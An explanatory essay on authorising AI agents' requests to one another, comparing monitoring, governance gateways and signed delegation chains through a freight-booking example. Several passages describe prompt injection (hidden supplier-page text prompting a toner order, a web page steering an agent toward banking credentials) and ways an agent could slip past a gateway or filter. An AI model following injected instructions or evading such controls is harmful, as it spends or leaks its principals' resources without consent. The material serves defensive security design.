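# Can monitoring and governance replace cryptographic verification between AI agents?

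## Agents, delegated authority and the question in dispute

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is any function outside the model that the program can call, such as a web search, a database query, a payment form or a command that restarts a server. A chatbot without tools can only list steps for the user to carry out, which is why Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes the user as the model's hands. An agent can book a meeting or place an order itself, and it can delegate part of the work to other agents. Agents therefore raise an old security question, which is how anyone can know that a program's request for money, files or system changes was approved by someone entitled to approve it.

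### How agents act and hand on work

A tool-using agent works in a loop. A developer gives the model a list of tool descriptions together with the user's request. The model writes a structured call that names one tool and fills in its arguments, ordinary software runs the call, and the result goes back into the model's input, where it affects the next choice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, places security decisions at the moment of the call, because that is when a plan becomes an action outside the model. The review counts calls that read data as well as calls that write it. Reading matters because, for example, strangers can send email to an inbox the agent reads, and a message can contain text that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from the person it works for. Security researchers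 call this prompt injection.

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that "action" tools, which edit files, run code or move money, rose from 27% of the tools available to AI agents in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open protocol that provides a common format for connecting an agent to tools and data. A server lists its tools, and the agent's software sends calls to them. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announces the protocol's current version, gives the example of a call to a tool named "search" with the query "otters".

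Agent2Agent (A2A) is a common format for handing work from one agent to another. Google launched it in April 2025, and it reached its first stable version in March 2026. Each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and send that agent tasks (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026).

A caller using MCP requests a function by name, while a caller using A2A hands over a job and gets back a task number, status updates and a result. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) stresses that the agent receiving the job is opaque, meaning the caller does not see its tools, memory, model or plan. In his example, a planning agent sends a route request to a vendor's agent that it has not interacted with before.

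### A purchase that passes through three companies

Suppose a manager lets a purchasing agent spend up to €5,000 in total with listed suppliers until Friday. The purchasing agent delegates one €800 shipment to another company's freight agent, which asks a carrier's agent to make the booking and charge the manager's company. Both the freight company and the carrier are on the manager's list, so nothing so far breaks the manager's limits.

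The carrier's agent must decide whether to accept a booking request from a freight agent. A third company would be charged for the booking, and the manager who started the process is not part of the conversation.

A principal is the person, organisation or agent on whose authority an action is taken. The manager is the purchasing agent's principal, and the purchasing agent is the freight agent's. Authority has to originate outside the software. Bucci and Lu maintain in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that no automated system generates its own authority. The organisation that deploys an agent can also set limits, and Surapani and colleagues give it a separate layer in their model because it can prohibit what a user requests. If the manager's company bans air freight, for example, the manager cannot authorise an agent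 to book it.

Delegation means passing part of one's authority to another agent, and a series of such steps is a delegation chain. The usual rule for a chain is attenuation, which means that each grant may be narrower than the one it came from but never wider. So the freight agent gets authority for one shipment at €800, but not for the remaining €4,200.

The freight agent may be able to spend more than it is allowed to. If the purchasing agent passed on its account password, the freight agent could spend whatever the account holds. Bucci and Lu call this the difference between capability and authority, and warn that without controls to separate the two, systems act to the limits of what they can do.

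### Who is asking, and whether the answer should be yes

Authentication establishes who sent a request, and authorisation determines whether the rules allow it. The carrier's agent can confirm that the message came from the freight agent without establishing whether the manager's company agreed to pay.

O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That?*, an article on delegation between agents, describes a similar case. A payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeper asks a banking agent to transfer the money. Only the banking agent needs the power to move money. The bookkeeper needs to know that the first request came from an authorised payer, and the banking agent needs to know that the second came from an authorised bookkeeper.

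Both protocols address this only in part and leave much of it to whoever uses them. In MCP, a server can demand an access token, a string that a separate authorisation server issues, usually after a user clicks to agree. The MCP server must check that the token was meant for it, and it should refuse a token whose permissions are too narrow for the call. But Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the relevant part of the specification, makes all of this optional. The tokens are also bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

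A2A requires each agent to run authorisation checks but leaves the rules behind those checks to the implementer. It also lets an agent stop in the middle of a task and ask for permission, and other agents can pass the request back up the chain until it reaches a person. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity software for agents, quotes a statement in the specification's working draft that the protocol does not define the scope, form, validity or revocation of the resulting permission. The freight agent could pause, the purchasing agent could pass its question to the manager, and the manager could approve, but A2A would not define whether that approval covers one booking or ten. AGNTCY is promoting its own solution to this gap, but the gap is evident in the text it quotes.

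### Keys and signatures

Cryptographic verification means checking signatures or proofs that only the holder of a secret key could have made. The signer starts with a key pair, two mathematically linked values. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. There are then two operations:

- signature = Sign(private key, message)
- Verify(public key, message, signature) = yes or no

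A signature check passes when someone has used the matching private key to sign exactly that message. If the algorithm is sound, producing a valid signature without the private key would take far more computing than is practical. If the manager signs a grant for €5,000 and someone changes it to €50,000 in transit, the check fails.

The same procedure protects A2A's agent cards. According to the second part of Ghumare's guide, the publisher's software first puts the card into a standard form, with fixed ordering and spacing, so that both sides compute over identical bytes. It then signs the card with the private key. The receiving software fetches the published key and checks the signature. If the address on the card has been altered, the check fails.

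A signature has an advantage over a password or a bearer token because the signer never has to hand over the secret. However, a thief who copies the private key can produce signatures as valid as the owner's. A valid signature also doesn't make the signer trustworthy, and Ghumare notes that the client still has to decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

What a signature proves also depends on the message signed. If the freight agent signs "please book this shipment", the carrier learns who is asking, which is authentication. For authorisation, the carrier needs a signed statement of permission, or a chain of them, that leads back to the manager's company and covers this booking.

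### Two meanings of "unauthorised"

People call an agent's action unauthorised in two different situations, which Bucci and Lu distinguish. A system can perform a task accurately but exceed its authority, or it can stay within its authority and produce results that nobody wanted.

*Action without permission* is an action for which no valid grant existed. For example, after booking the €800 shipment, the freight agent asks the carrier for another one at €1,200 and charges that to the manager's company as well, though nobody granted it permission to do so. If the carrier requires a signed grant and checks it, it will refuse before any money moves. Otherwise it will make the booking, and the manager's own logs may not record it, because the exchange took place between two other companies.

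An agent can also gain access it was never granted without anything that looks like fraud. O'Reilly describes a finance assistant that has access to a customer database and asks another agent to summarise some accounts. The second agent is now working on customer records, though no policy gave it access to them. The article calls this a ghost permission.

*Misuse of permission* is an action that a valid grant covers but the principal did not want. Suppose the purchasing agent reads a listed supplier's product page, which contains hidden instructions for purchasing software to order €3,000 of printer toner, and the agent places the order. The supplier is on the list, the total is under €5,000, the grant has not expired, and the agent's signature is genuine. The order passes every check of the grant, which proves that the agent was entitled to place it, but the manager did not want the toner.

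The answer depends on which kind of unauthorised action is more common. If most are like the €1,200 booking, missing verification is a very plausible cause. If most are like the toner order, better proofs would have changed almost nothing, and the useful control would have been one that detected an odd order or held it for human approval. A statistic about "unauthorised agent actions" that mixes the two kinds cannot show which control was missing.

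Whether an agent has misused a permission or acted without one depends on how precisely the grant was written. If the manager had written "packaging materials only", the toner order would have been an action without permission, and a check could have stopped it. Many grants are much coarser. Surapani and colleagues point out that an ordinary permission such as "email.send" does not specify the recipient, the content or the task. So part of what looks like misuse is loose drafting, though probably not all of it. Their example of a typical instruction, "triage these tickets", gives a goal without any limits that a machine could check, and a manager who had to list every unwelcome purchase in advance would save little work by delegating.

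### The claim and its two parts

The disputed claim is that agents need cryptographic proof of authorisation for requests from other agents, because monitoring and governance show an organisation what its agents did but do not prove that a particular request was authorised. According to the claim, the lack of such proof also leads to more unauthorised action than the lack of monitoring or governance does.

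NHI Mgmt Group's *What do organisations get wrong about observing AI agent behaviour?* (2026) says that organisations confuse logs with evidence of authorisation. O'Reilly similarly notes that a log may show that one service called another without showing that anyone authorised the delegation. a16z crypto's *Agents are starting to operate real systems* reports that agents have no widely adopted way to prove to each other whom they represent and what they may do. In Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (2026), the head of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, asks for a verifiable identity for every agent, clear limits on every transaction and a way to trace each action to a person who can withdraw the agent's authority.

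Most of these sources have something to gain. The O'Reilly author is developing a delegation protocol, a16z crypto invests in blockchain companies, and the FIDO Alliance writes authentication standards. They may still be right, but their interests are a reason to want more evidence than their hypothetical workflows before accepting a ranking of risks.

The claim has two parts, and they need separating because someone can accept one and reject the other.

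The first part of the claim, that monitoring and governance cannot *replace* verification, concerns what each control can do. Monitoring means recording or inspecting what agents do, during or after the action. A governance layer is broader and consists of an organisation's registers, policies, approvals and enforcement points for its agents. An enforcement point is a component that every request must pass through and that can refuse a request before it takes effect. The claim is stronger for monitoring than for governance, because an enforcement point can block a request rather than only report what happened.

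The second part of the claim is that missing verification is the more important gap. Reasoning about what logs can prove cannot establish this, because showing that monitoring can't replace verification doesn't show which gap does more harm. Even the O'Reilly article, which criticises logs, concludes that a complete solution will likely need both delegation tokens and behavioural monitoring. That conclusion supports the first part of the claim but doesn't settle which gap matters more.

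Others rank the gaps differently. Srikumar and Nguyen think the most urgent gap is in real-time monitoring, which they consider not yet mature at the scale at which companies are deploying agents. One of their examples is a prompt injection hidden in a web page, which directed Perplexity's Comet agent to a user's banking site to extract credentials. Surapani and colleagues say the main unresolved gaps are enforcement at the moment of the call and limits on the combined effect of individually permitted actions. The manager's €5,000 ceiling is a limit on combined effect, and the carrier, which sees only a single request for €800, cannot tell how much of the €5,000 is left.

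Choosing between these rankings requires evidence of what the agent did in actual failures, whether any valid grant of authority covered it, and which control would have stopped it.

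## What monitoring and governance layers do: record, detect and block

Whether monitoring "only tells you what happened" depends on which product someone has in mind. Companies use the word for logs, for alerting tools and sometimes for gateways that can refuse a payment. It helps to sort these controls by when they act:

- *Recording* keeps an account of an action for people to use afterwards.
- *Detecting* means that a rule, a model or a person flags an action as suspicious, while the agent is working or later.
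- *Blocking* means that an enforcement point refuses a request before it takes effect.

A log would record the €3,000 toner order. A detector might flag it as unusually large, and an employee could then phone the supplier and try to cancel it. A gateway that holds every order above €1,000 for approval would keep the order from reaching the supplier until someone had looked at it.

The slogan is therefore true of recording, false of blocking, and partly true of detecting, because an alarm sometimes comes early enough to stop the rest of a job.

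| Control | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Log or trace | After each step | Records |
| Register of agents and their owners | Before any action, as reference data | Nothing alone; a gateway can refuse agents missing from it |
| Written policy | Before any action, as an instruction to staff and developers | Nothing alone; a gateway can enforce the parts that someone turns into rules |
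| Alert rule or monitoring model | During or after the action | Detects; blocks only if the action waits for the result |
| Review of past runs by a person | After the action | Detects |
| Approval by a person | Before the action | Blocks, if the action waits |
| Policy gateway | Before the action | Blocks |

An organisation could have a complete register and a careful policy and still have nothing that refuses a request.

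### What the records contain

A developer guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) describes current recording practice. Standard server monitoring tools track error rates and response times, but miss most of what goes wrong with agents. A run can finish without an error after calling the wrong tool or working from stale data. The guide therefore recommends a trace, a tree with the whole run at the top and every model and tool call beneath it. An agent that receives part of the work gets its own trace, linked to its parent's.

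The July 2026 version of MCP standardizes the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier from the agent's software to a tool server and on to whatever that server calls. This lets a company link records from several systems, but the identifier is not evidence that the caller had permission.

A good trace can still include information about permission. AAIF suggests recording, for every tool call, whether it had effects outside the system and whether someone approved it. The organisation makes this record itself. Its staff may have every reason to believe it, but another company would have to take their word that the approval took place.

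Privacy also limits what the record contains. Tool arguments can include personal data, passwords or trade secrets, so the guide advises developers to remove sensitive content before the trace leaves their own systems, and to keep full prompts and answers only for sampled runs, failures and debugging. In its sample entry for a tool call, a redaction marker replaces the arguments. If a company redacted payment calls this way, an investigator could see that an agent had called the payment tool but not how much it had asked to pay.

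Cost also limits what can be recorded. Srikumar and Nguyen consider a bank whose agents sign up new clients. They judge that keeping and processing a record of every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents would be impractically expensive, though they give no figure. Some of the data would also be held by other companies that do not share it. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend recording less detail overall and concentrating on high-stakes agents, and they point to network engineers, who may log only one data packet in 1,000.

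Random sampling of that kind is better for studying traffic patterns than for finding a few bad actions. Suppose ten of a day's actions are unauthorised and the company records one action in 1,000, chosen at random. The chance that it records any of the ten is about 1%. Their other suggestion, to record in proportion to the stakes, works better here because a company can record every payment and very few meeting summaries.

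### The arithmetic of false alarms

Detection is statistically difficult because unauthorised actions are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are unauthorised. Its detector catches 90% of the unauthorised actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

- Real alarms: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- False alarms: 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100
- Share of alarms that are real: 9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

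About eleven in twelve alarms are therefore false, even though most people would call the detector accurate. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the 109 alarms takes about 27 hours, a day's work for three or four people. They spend roughly three hours on review for each real case they find, and the detector still misses one unauthorised action a day.

Timing makes this worse. If the unauthorised action is an irreversible two-second transfer, a 15-minute review will end long after the money has gone, even if the reviewer starts at once. The company could make flagged actions wait for review, which would make the detector part of an enforcement point, but this would also delay about 100 legitimate actions a day. That delay may be acceptable for large payments but not for web searches.

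Following a simple check with a more careful one leaves fewer false alarms to review. If the second check keeps 90% of the real alarms and discards 90% of the false ones, about 8 real and 10 false alarms remain, and reviewing them takes four and a half hours. This assumes that the second check does not make the same mistakes as the first.

Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic uses this design for its "constitutional classifiers", which look for policy violations in a model's output. A light check runs on all traffic, and a more compute-intensive analysis runs on the small share that it flags. They say this cut the additional computing cost from 23% to about 1%. Automated monitoring therefore no longer always adds a fifth or more to the cost of running a model, which was an older complaint about it. But these classifiers examine what a model writes, and judging whether a purchase was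 authorised may require information from outside the conversation, such as the terms of a contract.

Computing costs have fallen faster than the need for human judgement. Srikumar and Nguyen note that cybersecurity analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. That figure comes from a related profession, so it is only a rough indication of what reviewers of agents will face. Their bank example suggests that reviewing agents could be harder. The reviewer has to decide whether an agent's judgement about a client was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as practice in sorting alerts.

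To save reviewers' time, AAIF proposes queuing runs for review if they have effects outside the system, high costs, repeated retries or a change of permissions. The reviewer starts with a summary generated from the trace. The agent's own account is a poor substitute because it contains what the model concluded about its work and may leave out a failed step. Checking only the final result isn't enough either. AgentLens, a 2026 study of coding agents cited in AAIF's guide, classified 10.7% of successful runs in its sample as lucky passes because the agent had retried blindly, undone its own progress or skipped verification.

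Some signals can trigger a stop automatically. The guide describes circuit breakers, which pause or end a run when it exceeds a limit on cost, steps or duration, and loop breakers, which trigger when an agent keeps repeating itself. These work well against a runaway agent. The toner order would probably get past both, because it is one ordinary purchase in a run of normal length.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

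The EU's AI Act requires both event logging and human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems. Article 12 says these systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and follow how the systems operate. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The Act therefore requires more than a record, but being able to interrupt a system is not the same as checking every request. Neither article requires one agent to prove to another that it has permission to act.

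These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July delayed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A purchasing agent would probably be in neither group, but an agent that assesses people's creditworthiness would be in the first.

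The later dates give companies more time to build the monitoring systems such rules depend on, but Srikumar and Nguyen point out that companies in industries from banking to healthcare are already deploying agents.

### When it is enough to act afterwards

Late detection is less serious if the damage can be reversed. Lampson (2013) argues in *Retroactive Security* that computer security has relied on access control, meaning rules about who may do what, and that this has failed. He says security outside computing works mostly after the event. Burglars stay away from his house because they fear prison, and the financial system is safe mainly because banks can undo almost any transaction. He would therefore put more effort into finding and punishing offenders and into reversing the damage that malicious software does.

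The best argument for monitoring as a defence in its own right is deterrence. Suppose the manager's company finds the freight agent's €1,200 booking on its monthly statement, disputes the charge and gets the money back, and the freight company loses a customer. The prospect of that loss gives the freight company a reason to control its agent, even if nobody blocks the booking.

But this argument gives opponents of cryptographic verification only limited support. Lampson keeps access control in a coarser form, and he names authentication and auditing as the most important features of a retroactive system. A company can't bill or punish anyone if it doesn't know who acted. In the €1,200 dispute, a request signed with the freight company's key would be strong evidence of where the request came from, while an unsigned entry in the carrier's log would be easier to deny.

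Some damage also can't be undone. Unlike a payment, which a bank can return, the disclosure of a customer file can't be reversed. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it, and no later correction could guarantee that nobody had copied the data. Lampson gives familiar examples but no measurements, so it remains unclear how much agent activity is reversible. When an action is irreversible, a company can prevent the damage only by refusing the request beforehand.

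### What an enforcement point needs

The standard account of such refusals is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reports the work of a panel that the US Air Force had asked how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The panel assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run his own programs, whereas earlier defences aimed to keep outsiders away from the machine. An agent with a valid account and a hidden instruction in its input poses a similar problem, even though neither the agent nor its owner is malicious.

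The panel's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that user may do. One can picture the list as a grid with users in the rows, resources in the columns and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. A mechanism that does this job has to meet three conditions:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
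- Every attempt passes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied these conditions to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, so some attempts to access memory bypassed it. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely.

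Gateways for agents can fail in the same ways. If the purchasing agent also has a web browser and a saved password, it can bypass the gateway by ordering through the supplier's website. If it can edit the spending rules file, the gateway will enforce whatever the agent writes there. Surapani and colleagues therefore want a check at every tool call instead of a broad credential given to the agent once at the start.

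Gateways that use a language model to judge requests have trouble meeting the size condition. A developer can very thoroughly test a rule that holds orders above €1,000, but nobody can test a language model on everything it might read. Trying to break in is no substitute because, as Anderson observed, a system's security is still unknown when testers find no way around its controls. A model may still be useful as a detector in front of the fixed rules, but it cannot give the kind of assurance the panel had in mind.

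Anderson also states that the reference monitor concept presupposes reliable identification of every user at all times, and protected communication between the users and the system. A gateway cannot enforce the purchasing agent's permissions if another program can pose as that agent. Within one company, the login system usually supplies this identification, often through cryptographic tokens. So even a governance layer that blocks requests perfectly well probably relies on cryptographic verification.

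### Which rules a watching mechanism can enforce

Even a perfectly built enforcement point cannot enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out the limits of mechanisms that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. His analysis covers reference monitors, firewalls and most similar controls.

Write σ for a run, meaning a sequence of steps, and P(σ) for the statement that the run is acceptable. A rule that such a mechanism can enforce must meet these requirements:

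- *Each run stands alone.* A program obeys the rule if P(σ) is true of every run σ, without comparing one run with another.
- *Later steps cannot repair a violation.* If P(τ) is false for a finite run τ, it is false for every run that begins with τ. The mechanism cannot see the future, and the program might stop before it makes good.
- *Every violation shows up after finitely many steps.* If P(σ) is false, then for some number i it is already false of the first i steps of σ.

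Rules that meet all three are *safety properties*. Informally, they say that some bad thing never happens.

In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The mechanism needs to track only whether a read has taken place. It allows everything before the first read, and after that it stops the program if it tries to send. A company could use the same rule to keep an agent from emailing anyone once it has opened the customer database. The manager's €5,000 ceiling is also a safety property, provided that the mechanism monitors every order and keeps a running total.

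The rule works only if its author has found every way the program can send a message. Schneider acknowledges that this is difficult in practice, because there may be many ways, some of them well hidden. An agent forbidden to send email might put the same data into a web address and then open it.

Ordinary access control is a safety property, since the bad thing it rules out is an attempt to do something outside one's permissions. An enforcement point can therefore refuse the freight agent's €1,200 booking if no valid grant covers it, as long as the enforcement point has reliable information about which grants exist.

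A mechanism that monitors a single run cannot enforce control of information flow, because whether one piece of information influenced another depends on what would have happened in other runs. Saying that the hidden text caused the toner order means that the agent would not have placed the order without that text, and monitoring one run cannot establish this. The mechanism can enforce a stricter rule instead, for example that the agent may not order anything after reading an outside web page. That rule would stop the toner order, but also most of the purchases the manager wants. Schneider notes that stricter substitutes can have serious drawbacks, the extreme case being a rule that forbids every run.

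A rule against orders that the manager would not want might well be a safety property, because a violation happens at an identifiable step. But the mechanism needs a test that a computer can apply at that step, and the manager's wishes are only partly written down.

A mechanism that works by stopping a program also cannot force it to act. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. The mechanism can prevent the seller's program from doing anything else until it delivers, but the program may halt and deliver nothing. Such a mechanism also cannot enforce a limit on how many seconds anyone may wait, even though that limit is a safety property, because time keeps passing after the program halts.

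These limits apply to mechanisms that can only watch and halt. A mechanism that can insert or suppress individual actions can enforce some additional rules. Analysing a program before it runs can reveal things that watching it run cannot, but this helps little with agents, because an agent's next step depends on a language model and on whatever the model has just read.

### Two published policy layers

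*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a blocking layer that checks an action after the agent's permission is confirmed and before the action is carried out. It targets misuse of permission, such as a refund that is within an agent's limit but that the owner would have wanted a manager to see.

AgentBound describes every proposed action in a standard form that lists the operation, resource, details, risk and circumstances. It then checks the action against the agent's delegated permissions, the owner's signed instructions, and the website or service's description of what the action will do and whether it can be reversed. Each check yields "permit", "review" or "deny", and the strictest result applies. In the paper's example, an advertising agent has permission to launch a campaign, but the owner's instructions require a review, so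 the launch waits for a person's approval. That approval satisfies the review but could not overturn a denial.

Afterwards the agent and AgentBound both sign a receipt. The receipt identifies the versions of the rules that were in force, so an outsider can repeat the decision and check the result. AgentBound, which its authors present as governance, therefore relies on cryptographic signatures for both the owner's instructions and the record.

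How well AgentBound works is unknown, because Kaul and colleagues have defined a benchmark but not yet published results. They assume that no action can bypass the layer and that nobody has stolen the signing keys, and they do not claim to defend against prompt injection. If hidden text led the purchasing agent to order toner, AgentBound could hold the order only if a rule covered it.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, concentrate on action without permission. Their system, from a Huawei research centre, keeps a live graph of who has delegated what to whom. An enforcement point intercepts each request and consults the graph. To open a document, an agent must meet two conditions at that moment:

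- A chain of valid delegations connects it to a person who may open the document.
- It has an active session in the part of the organisation to which the document belongs.

Delegations can expire, apply only in certain circumstances or limit how many times agents may pass them on. When someone withdraws a delegation, the agent loses access at the next check unless another valid chain supports that access. Ibrahim and Li prove that, under their assumptions, the system never grants an agent access without a person's permission, a delegation chain and a suitable session.

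In their example, Alice lets a planning agent work on a project, and the planner gives a second agent the right to read documents. One document contains a prompt injection, an instruction to push the project's code to production. The second agent may try to follow it, but it has no rights over the code, so the enforcement point refuses the attempt. The injection can still do harm within the permissions the agent already has.

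Speed does not seem to be an obstacle. Ibrahim and Li ran the checks on an ordinary laptop processor, with artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest case, with about 786,000 relations, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds, about 30% longer than without the agent rules. The average time more than doubled because a few checks were much slower. Permissions in real organisations are messier than in the artificial data, but this delay is tiny compared with a 15-minute review.

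The graph needs no signed proof of each delegation, because the organisation's own system keeps the record and answers the question. Its entries must be trustworthy, so the design takes them from login services and other components that the organisation trusts. Ibrahim and Li therefore assume a single, centrally run trust domain, meaning a set of systems under one authority that can identify all its members. The manager's company could run such a graph for its purchasing agent and refuse the agent's excessive orders. The carrier that receives the €1,200 booking belongs to a different company, so its agent cannot consult the graph unless someone gives it access.

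## How one agent proves its authority to another

The carrier cannot look up delegations in another company's system, so the freight agent has to provide evidence of its authority. It can do this with a signed delegation chain. Each party that passes on authority signs a short document, called a grant here, and the last agent in the chain attaches all the grants to its request.

### The freight booking, signature by signature

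Suppose the manager's company, the purchasing agent and the freight agent each have a key pair. The carrier's agent already has the company's public key, perhaps from the contract between the two firms. The chain then consists of three documents:

- *The manager's grant.* Whoever holds the purchasing agent's key may spend up to €5,000 in total with listed suppliers until Friday at 18:00, and may delegate. The manager signs this with the company's key.
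- *The freight grant.* Whoever holds the freight agent's key may book one shipment with this carrier, for up to €800, until Thursday at 18:00, and may not delegate. The purchasing agent signs this.
- *The booking request.* It asks the carrier to book the shipment for €800 and charge the manager's company. It includes the carrier's name, the time and a number that the freight agent has never used before. The freight agent signs this.

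Each grant contains the public key of the agent that receives it, so the carrier needs to know only the company's key in advance. The carrier finds the purchasing agent's key in the manager's grant and the freight agent's key in the freight grant.

Before accepting the booking, the carrier's agent checks the following:

1. *Root key.* The key behind the manager's grant is the one the carrier has on file for the manager's company.
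2. *Signatures.* The manager's grant verifies with the company's key, the freight grant with the purchasing agent's key, and the request with the freight agent's key.
3. *Attenuation.* The freight grant allows nothing that the manager's grant forbids. €800 is within €5,000, Thursday comes before Friday, and the carrier is a listed supplier.
4. *Fit.* The request asks for nothing beyond the freight grant.
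5. *Expiry.* Neither grant has run out.
6. *Revocation.* Nobody has withdrawn a grant or reported a key stolen.
7. *Freshness.* The request is recent, and its one-time number is new to the carrier.
8. *Possession.* The requester holds the freight agent's private key. The signature on the request shows this, because it covers a new number and the carrier's name, and nobody could have copied it from an earlier message.

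The third and fourth checks amount to one condition, where ⊆ means "allows no more than":

request ⊆ freight grant ⊆ manager's grant

For the price, that is €800 ≤ €800 ≤ €5,000. Four attempts that the carrier should refuse show what the checks do.

*The freight agent asks for €900.* All three signatures are valid, but the amount exceeds the €800 limit in the freight grant. The freight agent cannot raise that limit without invalidating the purchasing agent's signature. Writing itself a new grant for €900 would also fail, because the freight grant allows only €800 and rules out delegation. The €1,200 booking that nobody asked for fails for the same reason.

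*The grant has expired.* The request arrives on Thursday at 19:00. The freight agent cannot extend the old grant, but the purchasing agent could issue a new one because its own authority lasts until Friday.

If someone sends the same request twice, the carrier recognizes the copy because it has already recorded the number in it. If the sender changes the number, the freight agent's signature no longer matches. If the carrier refuses every request more than five minutes old, it needs to keep only the numbers from the last five minutes.

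Suppose a thief finds both grants in a log file and attaches them to a booking of their own. Both grants are genuine, but the new request also needs a signature made with the freight agent's private key, which the thief doesn't have. A stolen bearer token would have worked because it doesn't require that signature.

Some of these checks need information that the documents can't contain. A grant signed on Monday can't show that the manager withdrew it on Tuesday, so the carrier has to ask someone or rely on grants that expire quickly. Limits on how many times a grant can be used are also hard to check. The carrier can remember that it has already used the freight grant for one shipment. But if the grant had been valid with any listed carrier, the freight agent could have shown it to two of them on the same afternoon, and each would have found it valid. The freight grant in the example therefore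 names a single carrier.

### Older designs that agents can reuse

The reasoning behind such chains goes back to *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, a 1992 paper by Lampson, Abadi, Burrows and Wobber. They treated people, programs and keys alike as principals and defined a relation between them called "speaks for". If A ⇒ B stands for "A speaks for B", two of the rules are:

- If A ⇒ B and A makes a statement, others may treat the statement as B's.
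- If B states that A ⇒ B, then A ⇒ B.

The carrier then reaches its decision through a short derivation. The company's key speaks for the company, a statement signed with that key lets the purchasing agent speak for the company, and so on until the booking counts as the company's own request. In its basic form, "speaks for" passes on all of the company's authority, so a freight agent that spoke for the company could also order toner in its name. The 1992 paper limits this by letting a principal act in a role with fewer rights. Later designs put the limits in the token itself.

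The methods an agent can use to prove its authority to another differ mainly in who can narrow a permission, what the receiving party needs to check it, and what a thief can do with a copied credential.

| Design | Who can narrow it | What the carrier needs | Value of a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | Any holder | The issuer's secret key | Usually works until it expires |
| Biscuit token | Any holder | The issuer's public key | Usually works until it expires |
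| OAuth token exchange | An authorisation server | Trust in the server that issued the token | Works until it expires, unless the server ties it to a key |
| SPIFFE certificate | Nobody, because it carries an identity and no permissions | The public key of the issuing trust domain | None without the private key |

*Macaroons*, introduced in 2014, use message authentication codes (MACs). A MAC resembles a signature, but the same secret key both creates and checks it. The issuer computes a first tag from its secret, and every added limit produces a new tag from the previous one:

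- tag₀ = MAC(secret key, token number)
- tag₁ = MAC(tag₀, "shipments only")
- tag₂ = MAC(tag₁, "at most €800")

The freight agent receives the list of limits and only the last tag. It can add another limit by computing tag₃, but it cannot remove the €800 limit, because it would need tag₁ and cannot work backwards from tag₂. The carrier repeats the whole calculation from the secret key and compares the result with the tag it received. But with the secret key, the carrier could also issue itself any macaroon. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, therefore describes macaroons as suitable for a single trust domain in which the issuer trusts every verifier. The freight booking involves three companies, so it doesn't meet that condition.

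*Biscuit tokens* still let a holder add limits but not remove them, and they replace the shared secret with public-key signatures. The carrier can check a Biscuit token but can't forge one. The limits are rules written in Datalog, a small logic language, and the receiving software applies those from every block of the token together. Prakash rates Biscuit the best existing design but notes that it is only a token format. It doesn't define where the carrier finds the manager's public key, or where the token belongs in an MCP or A2A message.

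*OAuth token exchange* goes through a server at each step. The purchasing agent sends its access token to an authorisation server and gets back another, usually with fewer permissions and for a particular service. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can work between companies. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The agent exchanges its token for a signed grant in its own domain and presents that grant to the other company's authorisation server, which issues a token that its own systems accept.

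This arrangement works only if the carrier's server already trusts the server that signed the grant. Prakash's further objection, that the new token has no record of the chain behind it, is too strong. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes token exchange as identifying both the agent and the person it acts for, and the sample token in AGNTCY's article lists two agents, one nested inside the other.

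Contacting a server also allows two controls that a chain the carrier checks offline cannot provide. A server at the manager's company could add up all the orders so far and refuse to issue a token once the agents had spent €5,000. It could also stop issuing tokens as soon as the manager withdrew the grant.

Kasselman and colleagues also recommend *transaction tokens* for passing a request between the internal services of one company. Each token contains the details of a single transaction, such as the amount, so an attacker who finds one in a log cannot use it for a larger payment.

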